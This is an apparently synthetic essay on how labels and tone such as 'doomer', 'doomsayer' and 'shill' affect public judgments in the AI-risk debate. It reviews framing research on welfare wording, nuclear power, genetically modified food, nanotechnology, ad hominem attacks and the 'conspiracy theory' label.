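# Public framing of AI risk: how labels and tone affect who is taken seriously

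## Framing, connotation and tone: what they mean and how their effects are measured

People who argue publicly about artificial intelligence disagree on whether it could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. A warner here is someone who says publicly that it could, and a critic of AI worry is someone who argues that such fears are mistaken, exaggerated or harmful. The less neutral names that each side uses for the other include doomer, doomsayer, alarmist and fearmonger for warners, and denier, accelerationist and shill for critics. The public framing of AI risk covers these names and any other choice in presentation that steers a reader towards a judgment, such as which facts come first and how calm or mocking the writing is. Scholars of communication and politics have studied such choices for decades, mostly on subjects older than AI.

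In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that both were gambling with people's lives. Two headlines about him illustrate how labels for the same person can differ. Fortune called him a "researcher" in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), while the technology news site The Information called him a "doomsayer" in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

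Both headlines describe the same man and the same employer, and neither gives a reason to think the warning right or wrong. Both nouns are accurate, since Coxon did research and did predict a possible disaster, but they emphasize different facts about him. "Researcher" draws attention to how Coxon might know, while "doomsayer" draws attention to the prediction and associates him with people who have wrongly predicted the end of the world. The contrast is not complete, because the editors at The Information returned to "former Anthropic researcher" in the summary under their headline, and the verb "saw" rather suggests that there was something to see.

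### Frames

Druckman (2001) observed that the term framing usually lacks a precise and consistent definition, perhaps because so many disciplines use it. The most useful starting point is Entman's (1993) article *Framing*, written to bring some order to the field. Entman writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that favours a particular view of the matter. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience.

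A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels as aggressors and recommended US support for the other side. Many frames do only some of this. Forlini (2026), for example, complained in Fortune that Coxon's post did not tell readers what they were supposed to do.

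Entman also locates frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture. He warns that a frame in a text "does not guarantee" any influence on what the audience thinks. Readers have ideas of their own and may overlook what a text stresses or seize on something it barely mentions. A researcher who finds a frame in a thousand articles therefore still has to test readers to establish that it influences them.

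### Same facts in different words, or different facts

Equivalence framing means presenting the same information in different words. The standard demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants read that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

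Emphasis framing means selecting different facts or considerations about the same subject. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* distinguishes the two types by whether the frames are logically equivalent. Emphasis frames are not, because they direct attention to different aspects of an issue and so give the audience different information. Entman gives an example about AIDS from work by Paul Sniderman and colleagues. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with the disease when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. A respondent whose answer changes with the question need not be irrational, because the new wording may have drawn their attention to a relevant consideration.

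Pure equivalence is easiest to achieve with numbers and hard to find outside the laboratory. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman note in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* that almost none of the large political science literature on framing has applied equivalency framing to actual problems and their possible solutions. Names for people fall somewhere between equivalency and emphasis framing. "Researcher" and "doomsayer" can refer to the same man but describe him differently, so swapping one for the other changes the emphasis as well as the wording.

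### Connotation, labels and tone

A word's denotation is what it literally refers to. Its connotation is the attitude or association it carries beyond that, which dictionaries record poorly. Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987) reports that none of the nine dictionaries consulted noted a negative connotation for "welfare", the usual American word for public aid to people in need, although phrases such as "welfare queen" were in use.

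A label is a noun that sorts a person into a group. Labels can become hard to avoid. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. "Doomer", which dates from well before Coxon, may be that widely accepted in some circles.

Tone is the attitude that a whole text conveys toward its subject or its opponents, such as alarm, mockery or calm. It can differ from the connotation of the labels in the text. Forlini used a neutral label for Coxon, "former researcher", but opened the column wearily with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied the loaded word "doomer" to the moment rather than to Coxon. Labels can also flatter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used "whistleblower" in its headline,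 a word that implies there was wrongdoing to expose.

This is a problem for content analysis, which sorts many texts into categories by fixed rules and counts them. A researcher counting nouns would classify Forlini's column as neutral. In 1993, Entman similarly criticized researchers who add up positive and negative terms as though each affected readers equally.

The main words in the AI dispute differ in how much of the accusation belongs to their literal meaning.

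| Word | Used for | Literal meaning | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Warners | Expects AI to end in catastrophe | The belief comes from a gloomy temperament or a subculture |
| Doomsayer | Warners | Predicts disaster | Such prophecies always fail |
| Alarmist | Warners | Raises more alarm than the facts justify | The speaker lacks judgment and can be ignored next time too |
| Fearmonger | Warners | Spreads fear deliberately | The speaker gains from the fear and may not share it |
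| Denier | Critics of AI worry | Refuses to accept something established | The question is closed, and doubt about it is dishonest, as with denial of climate change |
| Accelerationist | Critics of AI worry | Wants AI development to go faster | The speaker does not care who gets hurt |
| Shill | Critics of AI worry | Promotes something for a hidden reward | Nothing the speaker says needs an answer |

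"Alarmist", "fearmonger", "denier" and "shill" all contain a charge that somebody could check, such as whether the alarm was excessive or whether anyone paid the person. "Doomer", "doomsayer" and "accelerationist" are harder to contest because their literal meaning often fits the person, so any damage comes from the connotation. Researchers have to measure whether the connotation does damage, and how much.

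### Measuring the effect of a word: "welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-documented case of a loaded word has nothing to do with AI. Since 1973 interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, have read out a list of public problems and asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. One item on the list is "welfare". From 1984 the survey's designers gave part of the sample "assistance to the poor" instead. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, give these answers for 2018:

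| Wording | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welfare" | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| "Assistance to the poor" | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.2% |

The survey randomly assigned each person to hear one of two wordings, which made it a survey experiment. The two groups should therefore resemble each other in income, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. With around a thousand people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points. A comparison between readers of Fortune and readers of The Information could not separate the effect of a headline from differences that existed between the readers before they saw it.

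The simplest way to measure the effect is to subtract the smaller share from the larger. In 2018 the difference was 73.2 minus 23.6, or 49.6 percentage points. The larger share was therefore about three times the smaller, not 50 percent larger. The gap was also large in earlier years. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents and found an average gap of 43.7 points, with no year below 38.

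Percentage points are no help in comparing studies that used different questions and scales. For that, researchers use a standardized effect size, which expresses the gap between two groups relative to how much individuals differ within them. The 2018 figures allow a worked example:

1. Score each answer: −1 for "too little", 0 for "about right", +1 for "too much".
2. Take the averages. They come to +0.15 for "welfare" and −0.66 for "assistance to the poor", a gap of 0.81.
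3. Find the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average. It is about 0.78 in the "welfare" group and 0.61 in the other, or roughly 0.70 for the two combined.
4. Divide the gap by the spread: 0.81 / 0.70 ≈ 1.2.

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so the welfare effect of 1.2 is very large. *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis by Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), pooled the results of 138 experiments on political framing. *Effect sizes in political science*, a compilation of meta-analyses, puts the median effect in their data at a correlation of 0.13, or about 0.26 on the scale above. The effect of "welfare" on American taxpayers is more than four times that, which makes it an extreme case from which to predict the effect of "doomsayer" on readers.

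Rewording alone does very little. In Smith's 2006 report, replacing "the military, armaments, and defense" with "national defense" moved answers by less than one point, and so did replacing "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries". The effect of "welfare" must therefore come from something particular to that word, and researchers disagree about what. Smith argued in 1987 that the word makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. In the 1984 data, people who wanted less spent on welfare were more likely to find their own taxes too high, while for "assistance to the poor" the relation was reversed. Smith also tested the idea that "welfare" is a code word for race and rejected it, because racial attitudes were as closely tied to answers about "the poor" as to answers about "welfare". Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, repeated the wording experiment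 with 1,590 people recruited online. The word had a much stronger effect on respondents who scored high on racial resentment, which fits poorly with Smith's conclusion about race.

Their overall effect was also smaller, at 0.27 compared with 0.81 in the 2018 survey, on the same scale from −1 to +1. The effect evidently depends on who answers, when they answer, or both.

A more basic objection is that the two phrases may not mean the same thing. Albertson and Jessee point to work by Gregory Huber and Celia Paris, who argue that the phrases bring different policies to respondents' minds. If so, part of the gap is a sensible response to a different question. A June 2024 experiment by the polling company YouGov gives this some support. It asked half of 1,105 adults about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", and found no significant difference.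 The poll was too small to detect gaps of a few points and did not repeat the General Social Survey's spending question, but it should have detected a gap of 40 points. Perhaps "the poor" contributes as much to the gap in the original experiment as "welfare" does.

### Four outcomes

The spending question measures only support for a policy. A label put on someone who warns about AI risk, or on a critic, could affect at least three other things: belief in the claim (whether readers think an AI catastrophe is likely), trust in the speaker (whether they think the person is competent and honest), and willingness to listen or speak (whether they read on, and whether they would voice the same view under their own name).

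These can vary independently. A reader may find Coxon sincere but think the prediction wrong, or accept the prediction but oppose every law proposed in response to it. The label "doomsayer" might lower trust in Coxon but attract more readers than "researcher" would.

The older surveys suggest that the choice of noun affects trust. In Smith's 1987 article, Americans rated "people on welfare" 19.5 degrees below "poor people" on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. This comparison is closer to the label "doomsayer" than the spending question is, because it concerns a name for people. It is weaker evidence, though, because the same respondents rated both groups, without random assignment, and the groups are not identical. The article also reports that 46 percent of respondents had a great deal of confidence in "colleges", but only 29 percent in "professors".

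A framing effect on one outcome is poor evidence for an effect on another. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small when participants saw competing frames, as people who follow the news ordinarily do. In September 2026, a reader could see Coxon described as a researcher, a whistleblower and a doomsayer within a few days.

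## Nuclear power, modified food and nanotechnology: how earlier technology risks were framed

In most framing experiments, participants see a short text once. A dispute over a new technology can last for decades, as supporters and opponents build up a stock of comparisons, slogans and pictures. Researchers have studied how this happened with nuclear power, with genetically modified food and with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre.

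### Nuclear power and its media packages

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) provides the longest record, tracing American media coverage from 1945 to the late 1980s. It sorts the coverage into "packages", each built around a frame. Metaphors, historical examples, catchphrases and pictures express the frame's central idea, and claims about causes, consequences and moral principles supply the reasoning. These parts are so familiar together that any one can bring the rest to mind, so a cartoonist can evoke a package without making an argument. People who share a package may still disagree about policy. For example, two believers in progress might differ over how many reactors to build.

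Gamson and Modigliani identified seven packages:

| Package | Central idea | Typical device |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is part of technological and economic development, and its opponents fear change | Would people still use kerosene lamps if the electric chair had come before the electric light? |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign suppliers | The Arab oil embargo of 1973 |
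| Soft paths | Society should save energy and use small, renewable sources | "Split wood, not atoms" |
| Public accountability | Companies profit from nuclear power and escape public control | If Exxon owned the sun, would there be solar energy? |
| Not cost-effective | Reactors cost more than they are worth | The white elephant |
| Runaway | People have released a force they cannot control | The genie out of the bottle, Frankenstein's monster |
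| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price will follow | Faust |

The last of these comes partly from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who supported nuclear power. In 1972, as director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering abundant energy in exchange for permanent vigilance.

Packages for framing a technology also describe the people who support or oppose it. Someone who accepts the progress package will tend to see opponents of reactors as timid or backward, while defenders will tend to look like mouthpieces for the industry to someone who accepts the public accountability package.

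Gamson and Modigliani studied four kinds of general-audience media: television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns. They looked in each for the characteristic elements of the packages, so one news report could contain several. This avoids the fault that Entman found in studies that simply add up positive and negative terms. Cartoons are useful evidence because they consist almost entirely of metaphor and image. They suited the Runaway package, which can be drawn as a monster, better than arguments about cost overruns.

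In the 1950s the progress package had hardly any competition. Public discussion separated nuclear power from the bomb, and dread of the bomb did little to reduce hopes for nuclear power. When fuel partly melted at the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, the accident received little coverage. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, the environmental movement and the oil crisis had given journalists other ways to tell the story. The public accountability and runaway packages now prevailed, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, which cites a Time cover with an ominous picture of the plant and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Stories about construction flaws and bad management at other plants followed. The comparison is rough because the two accidents were not equally serious, but it suggests that an accident becomes a symbol more easily when a package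 that explains it already exists.

Public support for nuclear power began to fall before the accident, so the "Nuclear Nightmare" cover cannot explain the decline. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* cites an early Harris poll in which supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one. In October 1978 the ratio was two to one. Support recovered somewhat after the burst of publicity about the accident died down.

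Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion as two parallel systems in which people make sense of an issue, and did not conclude that the media had changed people's minds. Journalists borrow ideas from activists, companies, officials and the public. People combine what they see in the news with their own experience and what friends tell them. The oil embargo could change both the coverage and the polls without either affecting the other. On this view, packages help explain some odd survey results, such as why many people supported nuclear power in general but not a plant in their own community. They had absorbed elements of more than one package, and the question about a local plant brought different elements to mind. This explanation is plausible, but comparing news content with polls cannot prove it.

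Researchers who study AI news have since adapted several of these packages.

### Three Mile Island and the social amplification of risk

Gamson and Modigliani's account leaves open how a particular accident comes to matter so much. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed an answer, with Three Mile Island as one of their main examples. They wanted to know why some events that technical experts consider minor cause great public concern and large social costs. Their term for the process comes from communications theory, in which a signal can become stronger or weaker each time somebody passes it on. Applied to Three Mile Island, it runs roughly as follows:

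1. Something happens. Part of a reactor core melted, but Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radioactivity released was unlikely to kill anyone.
2. People pass on information about it. Scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and neighbours all act as "amplification stations". Each selects part of what they hear, interprets it and sends on a new version.
3. Some features of the information increase concern. Kasperson and colleagues list its sheer volume, disagreement among experts, dramatic presentation and the connotations of the words. At Three Mile Island, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days frightened people near the plant and around the world.
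4. The audience decides what the event means. People rely on rules of thumb, on their values and on the opinions of those around them. A train wreck may kill many people without suggesting that railways are more dangerous than everyone thought. A small accident at a reactor can suggest that nobody understands or controls the technology.
5. People and institutions respond. Regulators made the rules stricter, public opposition grew, reactors around the world operated less and the utility that owned the plant suffered enormous losses.
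6. The consequences spread. Kasperson and colleagues thought that the accident may even have increased worry about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. They compare this to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond.
7. The response can change the physical danger. After the accident, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the riskiest stages of operation.

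The same process can also weaken concern, an effect Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. They mention radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that the public took too lightly.

A message from an "independent scientist" may pass filters that would stop a press release from the nuclear industry. Kasperson and colleagues hypothesize, but do not test, that adding or removing symbols may be the single most powerful way to amplify or attenuate a message. They also list events likely to alarm the public out of proportion to their direct effects. One is the resignation of a regulator or company official for reasons of conscience, which people may take to mean that the managers are hiding risks and cannot be trusted. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, 38 years later, closely resembles this example.

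Kasperson and colleagues described their work as a "fledgling conceptual framework" rather than a theory that could predict which events would be amplified. *Social amplification of risk*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially affected the size of the social and economic consequences. But amplification also depended systematically on characteristics of the risks themselves.

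Jagiello and Hills (2018) examined the second and third steps directly. They gave people balanced information about a topic and had each person pass a message to the next along a chain. Some chains dealt with nuclear power, which many people dread, and others with food additives, which they dread less. The further a message travelled, the more negative statements it contained, especially about nuclear power. Retelling by ordinary people was enough to produce this shift, without any journalists or activists involved. Showing people the original balanced text again did not undo the bias, although those who knew more about the subject were less affected.

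The main objection to the framework is to its central metaphor. An amplifier makes a signal louder, so the word implies that there is a correct level of concern, presumably the experts', and that the public departs from it. The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised this objection in a 1988 commentary. Kasperson and colleagues had tried to forestall it by denying that there is any "true" risk as opposed to a socially distorted one. They even argued that amplification can correct expert assessments that leave out fairness or loss of trust. But they start from the puzzle of strong reactions to minor risks, which makes little sense unless the experts' estimate is the baseline. Duckett and Busby (2013), in *Risk amplification as social attribution*, suggest treating amplification as something people accuse each other of. Someone who calls another person an alarmist is accusing them of amplifying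 a risk, and must already have a view of how large that risk is.

When an accident releases a known amount of radiation, experts can at least estimate the harm and compare it with the public's reaction. They have no such baseline for judging the reaction to a catastrophe that has not happened.

### "Frankenfood"

Opponents of genetically modified food could express a whole package in one word, "Frankenfood." Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, coined it in a letter to the New York Times in June 1992, after the US government had decided not to require special approval for most modified crops. Lewis wrote that if companies wanted to sell people Frankenfood, perhaps it was time for the villagers to light their torches and march on the castle. The joke relies on readers knowing the film versions of *Frankenstein*. It fits what Gamson and Modigliani call the runaway package, since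 scientists create something they cannot control, but it also has a hint of public accountability, since companies are selling the food.

The word later spread from the food to people who defended it. In February 1999, after British prime minister Tony Blair said that modified food was safe to eat, the front page of the Daily Mirror called him "The Prime Monster". Supporters of the technology, in turn, often described opponents as "anti-science".

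The word "Frankenfood" was American, yet American farmers planted modified crops on a vast scale, so the nickname alone is unlikely to explain Europe's resistance to them. Britain had also just been through the "mad cow disease" crisis, in which ministers assured the public that beef was safe before evidence emerged that it could transmit a fatal illness. That gave people a reason to doubt later assurances about food. We cannot tell from this history how much of the resistance came from the nickname and how much from that experience.

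In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2011), Druckman and Toby Bolsen used experiments to compare arguments with and without factual support. The arguments concerned modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy and electronics. They recruited several hundred voters in northern Cook County, Illinois, as they left polling places on the day of the 2008 presidential election.

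Druckman and Bolsen used emphasis framing, randomly varying which arguments each participant read. One argument for nanotubes stressed the cost and availability of energy, while one against them stressed unknown effects on health. Some participants read only the argument. Others also read a supporting fact, such as a study suggesting that nanotubes could double the efficiency of solar cells, or one in which mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes reacted as they do to asbestos.

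Arguments backed by a study changed people's opinions barely more than the same arguments without one. Factual knowledge also influenced opinions no more than background factors such as a person's values.

A follow-up survey tested how people judged information after they had formed a first opinion. Participants who had come to favour a technology found favourable information more convincing than unfavourable information, and the opposite was true of those who had come to oppose it. Both groups also tended to read neutral information as support for their existing view. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means processing evidence in a way that protects an existing belief.

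Some of this is reasonable. A single study of mice is weak evidence about people, so participants may have been right to give it little weight. People with good grounds for an opinion should also hold contradicting evidence to a higher standard. But these participants' grounds were a few sentences they had read shortly before, and counting neutral information as support is hard to defend. The sample was also limited to voters in one part of Illinois, and those who answered a second survey may have been unusually interested in the subject.

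Facts mattered more in a later pair of experiments. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, asked nationally representative samples about nanotubes and hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. They examined whether information about a scientific consensus could still influence opinions despite attempts to politicize it, that is, to exploit the uncertainty in science for political ends. Warning people in advance about such attempts weakened their effect and gave the consensus more influence. Facts may have more influence when many scientists agree on them and readers expect attempts to cast doubt on them.

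### Nanotechnology: "grey goo" and balanced information

The best-known fear about nanotechnology came from one of its promoters. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped control, they might consume everything around them to make more copies and reduce the living world to what Drexler called "gray goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the scenario to a wider audience in a Wired essay in 2000, and Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about swarms of tiny machines, in 2002.

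Many chemists thought such machines impossible and resented the association, since most actual nanotechnology concerned materials such as coatings and powders. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, ended a published exchange with Drexler in 2003 with the words "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had already given technical reasons for doubting that the machines could work, but here he was objecting to the harm done by the warning. The same year, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. Charles replied in 2004 that the phrase was not his and that self-replicating robots belonged in science fiction, but that he had concerns about the technology. Drexler came to regret the phrase, which had drawn attention away from the possible benefits and more likely dangers.

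Most Americans seem not to have noticed the scare. A few years later, around 80 percent of the participants in a study by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that 90 percent nonetheless had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. This made nanotechnology a good subject for an experiment, because participants were willing to judge it but could have few memories of news stories or party positions to draw on.

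Kahan and colleagues tested the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that the public would become favourable to nanotechnology as it learned more. Some commentators had inferred this from polls in which the few people who claimed to know much about nanotechnology were much more favourable to it than everyone else. The experiment, published as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), involved about 1,800 Americans. One group answered questions about nanotechnology without further information, while another first read a balanced account of its possible risks and benefits.

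The researchers also measured participants' values along two dimensions. One, from individualist to communitarian, concerned how far people should look after themselves or each other. The other, from hierarchical to egalitarian, concerned how equally society should distribute authority and wealth. The balanced account made hierarchical individualists more likely than the uninformed group to see the benefits as greater than the risks, and made egalitarian communitarians more likely to see the risks as greater.

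Kahan's explanation is cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about a risk that fit one's values. Individualists who admire commerce have a motive to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because danger would justify restricting it, while egalitarians who blame commerce for inequality have a motive to believe that it is dangerous. Cultural cognition also accounts for the polls. Hierarchical individualists were more likely both to have learned about nanotechnology and to approve of it, so their knowledge may not have caused their approval. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan remarked that technology enthusiasts tend to be the first to hear about new technologies.

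One of two companion experiments that Kahan and Rejeski summarize attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional experts. Participants tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. When they saw experts with values like theirs on both sides, the groups' views moved closer together. Labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" may work in a similar way, since they give readers an impression of what sort of person is speaking before they read the argument. This is a guess, because the experiment did not use such labels. Other researchers later studied tone in an experiment on rude comments below an article about nanosilver.

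The other companion experiment varied which use of nanotechnology the text emphasized. Consumer goods pleased individualists and worried egalitarians and communitarians, while pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. The researchers then tried, without success, to please everyone by describing a profitable business in environmental clean-up. Texts that presented nanotechnology as protection against dangers such as arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons made participants more afraid of nanotechnology itself. A communicator who tries to reassure people by mentioning a worse danger may therefore alarm them instead.

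### Predictions for a new technology, and how they have held up

These studies suggest that when most people have no settled view of a technology, early arguments will matter more than later ones, because people judge what they hear later by their first impressions. They also suggest that information alone will not bring people to agree. If supporters of the technology all seem to come from one political camp and its critics from another, the public may divide in the same way before it knows much about the subject. Kahan and Rejeski expected nanotechnology to go "down the same path" as nuclear power and modified food unless somebody found better ways to communicate about it.

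Nanoparticles went into sunscreens, textiles and electronics without a national dispute. Modified food is also a poor example of cultural division, at least in the United States. Kahan (2015), in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, found that many Americans were concerned about it, but that concern hardly differed between left and right. The laboratory result on nanotechnology may still be correct. Kahan's team gave participants a reason to think about risks and benefits in a single sitting, whereas in ordinary life few politicians or activists made nanotechnology an issue, so most people never had to take a side. In that case, the experiment would show how a public can divide over a technology, but would not establish that it will.

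Sander van der Linden (2016), in *A Conceptual Critique of the Cultural Cognition Thesis*, argued that the theory behind the experiment is partly circular, because the questions used to measure people's values are close to the political attitudes that the values are supposed to explain. In a related experiment, Kahan and colleagues had reported that people who are good with numbers are more biased when they interpret data on a political subject, because they use their skill to defend their side. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated that experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* and did not find that skill with numbers increased the bias. Because the replication tested a different experiment and a more specific claim, it is a reason for caution about the theory but not evidence against the nanotechnology result.

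Early frames do not last forever, either. The progress package was almost unopposed when nuclear power began, but it lost that position in the 1970s. Nuclear power has since regained much of its appeal as a low-carbon energy source. *Risk to Reward* (Ainsworth, 2026) describes how Germany abandoned nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster and how, by 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz was calling that decision a "serious strategic mistake". Ainsworth notes that the change is usually explained by new circumstances, above all the need for secure energy and lower emissions, but argues that older ways of talking about nuclear power had kept ideas of both its promise and its danger available for later use. In Gamson and Modigliani's terms, energy independence was a package from the 1970s that became useful again.

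AI also differs from nanotechnology in that many people now use it at work or at home. Hardly anyone in Kahan's study could have checked a claim about nanotechnology against their own experience. Kasperson and colleagues expected direct experience to affect how people perceive a risk, but could not say whether it would raise or lower their concern, since it can make a hazard easier to imagine or make it seem manageable. A person who uses a chatbot every day may find warnings about AI less believable because the technology seems manageable, although that experience is little evidence about systems that do not yet exist.

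## Insults and accusations: experiments from other disputes over science

In the disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, names such as "Prime Monster" and "anti-science" were used amid arguments, accidents and scandals, which makes their effect hard to separate. Experiments can isolate the effect of the words. Researchers have tested several kinds of hostile wording about scientists and their claims, mostly on subjects other than AI, and the results differ a good deal.

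### Attacks on evidence, motives and competence

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on a scientist's evidence with attacks on the scientist. Participants read 24 short claims, for example that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Twelve were fillers to hide the purpose of the study. The other twelve each came from a named scientist. Six of these stood alone, and six came with a sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. The claims were invented or obscure, so that hardly anyone would have a settled opinion about them.

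Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), after being told to judge whether it was true, not whether they liked the scientist. Barnes and colleagues then compared each rating with the average for the same claim when it was presented alone. They ran the experiment with 439 college students and repeated it with 199 American adults from 39 states. The table shows the fall in support for the claim, in standard deviations.

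| Attack | What participants read in the foot powder example | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | The study had no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fraud in this study | Investigators found that the scientist had made up some of its data | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fraud in an earlier study | Investigators found that the scientist had made up data before | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Conflict of interest | The scientist had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years | 0.41 | 0.58 |
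| Poor education | The scientist's degree came from a university with a reputation for very low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in the field consider the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A conflict of interest lowered support about as much as a serious flaw in the study did, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the data to do more damage than criticism of the person alone. Fraud in the study itself, which discredits both the data and the scientist, did no more damage than either kind of attack alone. The two attacks on competence had no statistically significant effect.

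The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a real effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. Among the students, the result for sloppiness would have been significant if it had been the only comparison, but it missed the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were making six. The adults' ratings moved in the same direction.

Some of the participants' distrust was reasonable. A paid consultant has a motive to find that the product works, and a scientist who has made up data once may do it again. Barnes and colleagues accept that an attack on a person can be relevant and is not always a fallacy. But a study with no control group cannot show that the powder lowered anyone's risk of cancer, while a consultant's study may be sound. The missing control group still did not matter more to participants, though one would expect it to. Some may not have understood the criticism, but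 Barnes and colleagues think most did, because the text explicitly presented it as a flaw.

Conditions in the experiment were more favorable to accusers than those in real disputes. The questionnaire presented every accusation as a fact, did not attribute it to a rival, and included no reply from the scientist. Participants also read about several accused scientists in one sitting, which may have made sloppiness seem trivial next to fraud.

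### "Conspiracy theory" as a name for a claim

The label "conspiracy theory" is more like "doomsayer" than an accusation of fraud is, because it invites people to dismiss a claim without identifying what is wrong with it. Several scholars had argued that the phrase discredits a claim regardless of the evidence for it. Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, noted that nobody had tested this, then ran two experiments with American workers recruited online.

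In the first experiment, 150 people rated how likely various claims were, from 1 to 5. Some claims were speculative, such as that the government secretly permits terrorism on its own soil, and others described real events, such as the government's mind-control experiments on unwitting citizens. The questions called each claim either an "idea" or a "conspiracy theory". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 with either label. The true claims averaged 3.23 as ideas and 3.34 as conspiracy theories, a difference that chance could easily explain.

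People may already have had opinions about these subjects, so the second experiment used an invented scandal. In it, 802 people read a news article in which Canada's governing party denied misusing public money to win an election. The headline began "Conspiracy Theories Emerge" for about half of them and "Corruption Allegations Emerge" for the rest. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely, plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering the accusations were. The average rating was 4.81 for "conspiracy theories" and 4.89 for "corruption allegations", a difference of 0.07 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. People inclined to believe in conspiracies reacted to the label no differently from other people.

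The title of Wood's article says that the label "does not reduce belief", which is a little stronger than the data support. The margin of error in the second experiment includes a fall of up to 0.23 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Another problem is that the word "allegations" in the comparison headline also implies that nothing has been proved, so both headlines may have lowered belief by a similar amount.

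Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the comparison with 170 people and again found that the label had no effect on belief. They then tested whether disbelief might lead people to use the label. In this second study, described in the British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a "conspiracy theory" does little to stop people from believing*, 199 students rated how much they agreed with various statements and how much they considered each one a conspiracy theory. The less they believed a statement, the more willing they were to use the label. People who call Jacob Coxon a doomsayer may likewise have rejected the warning before they chose the word.

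More dismissive wording, however, has reduced belief in a claim. About 1,000 American adults rated one of three statements about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). The average was 6.25 for the plain statement that people other than Lee Harvey Oswald were involved, and 6.22 for the statement that this "conspiracy theory" was justified. For the statement that the belief was unjustified and "just another conspiracy theory", support for the belief averaged 4.78, about half a standard deviation lower.

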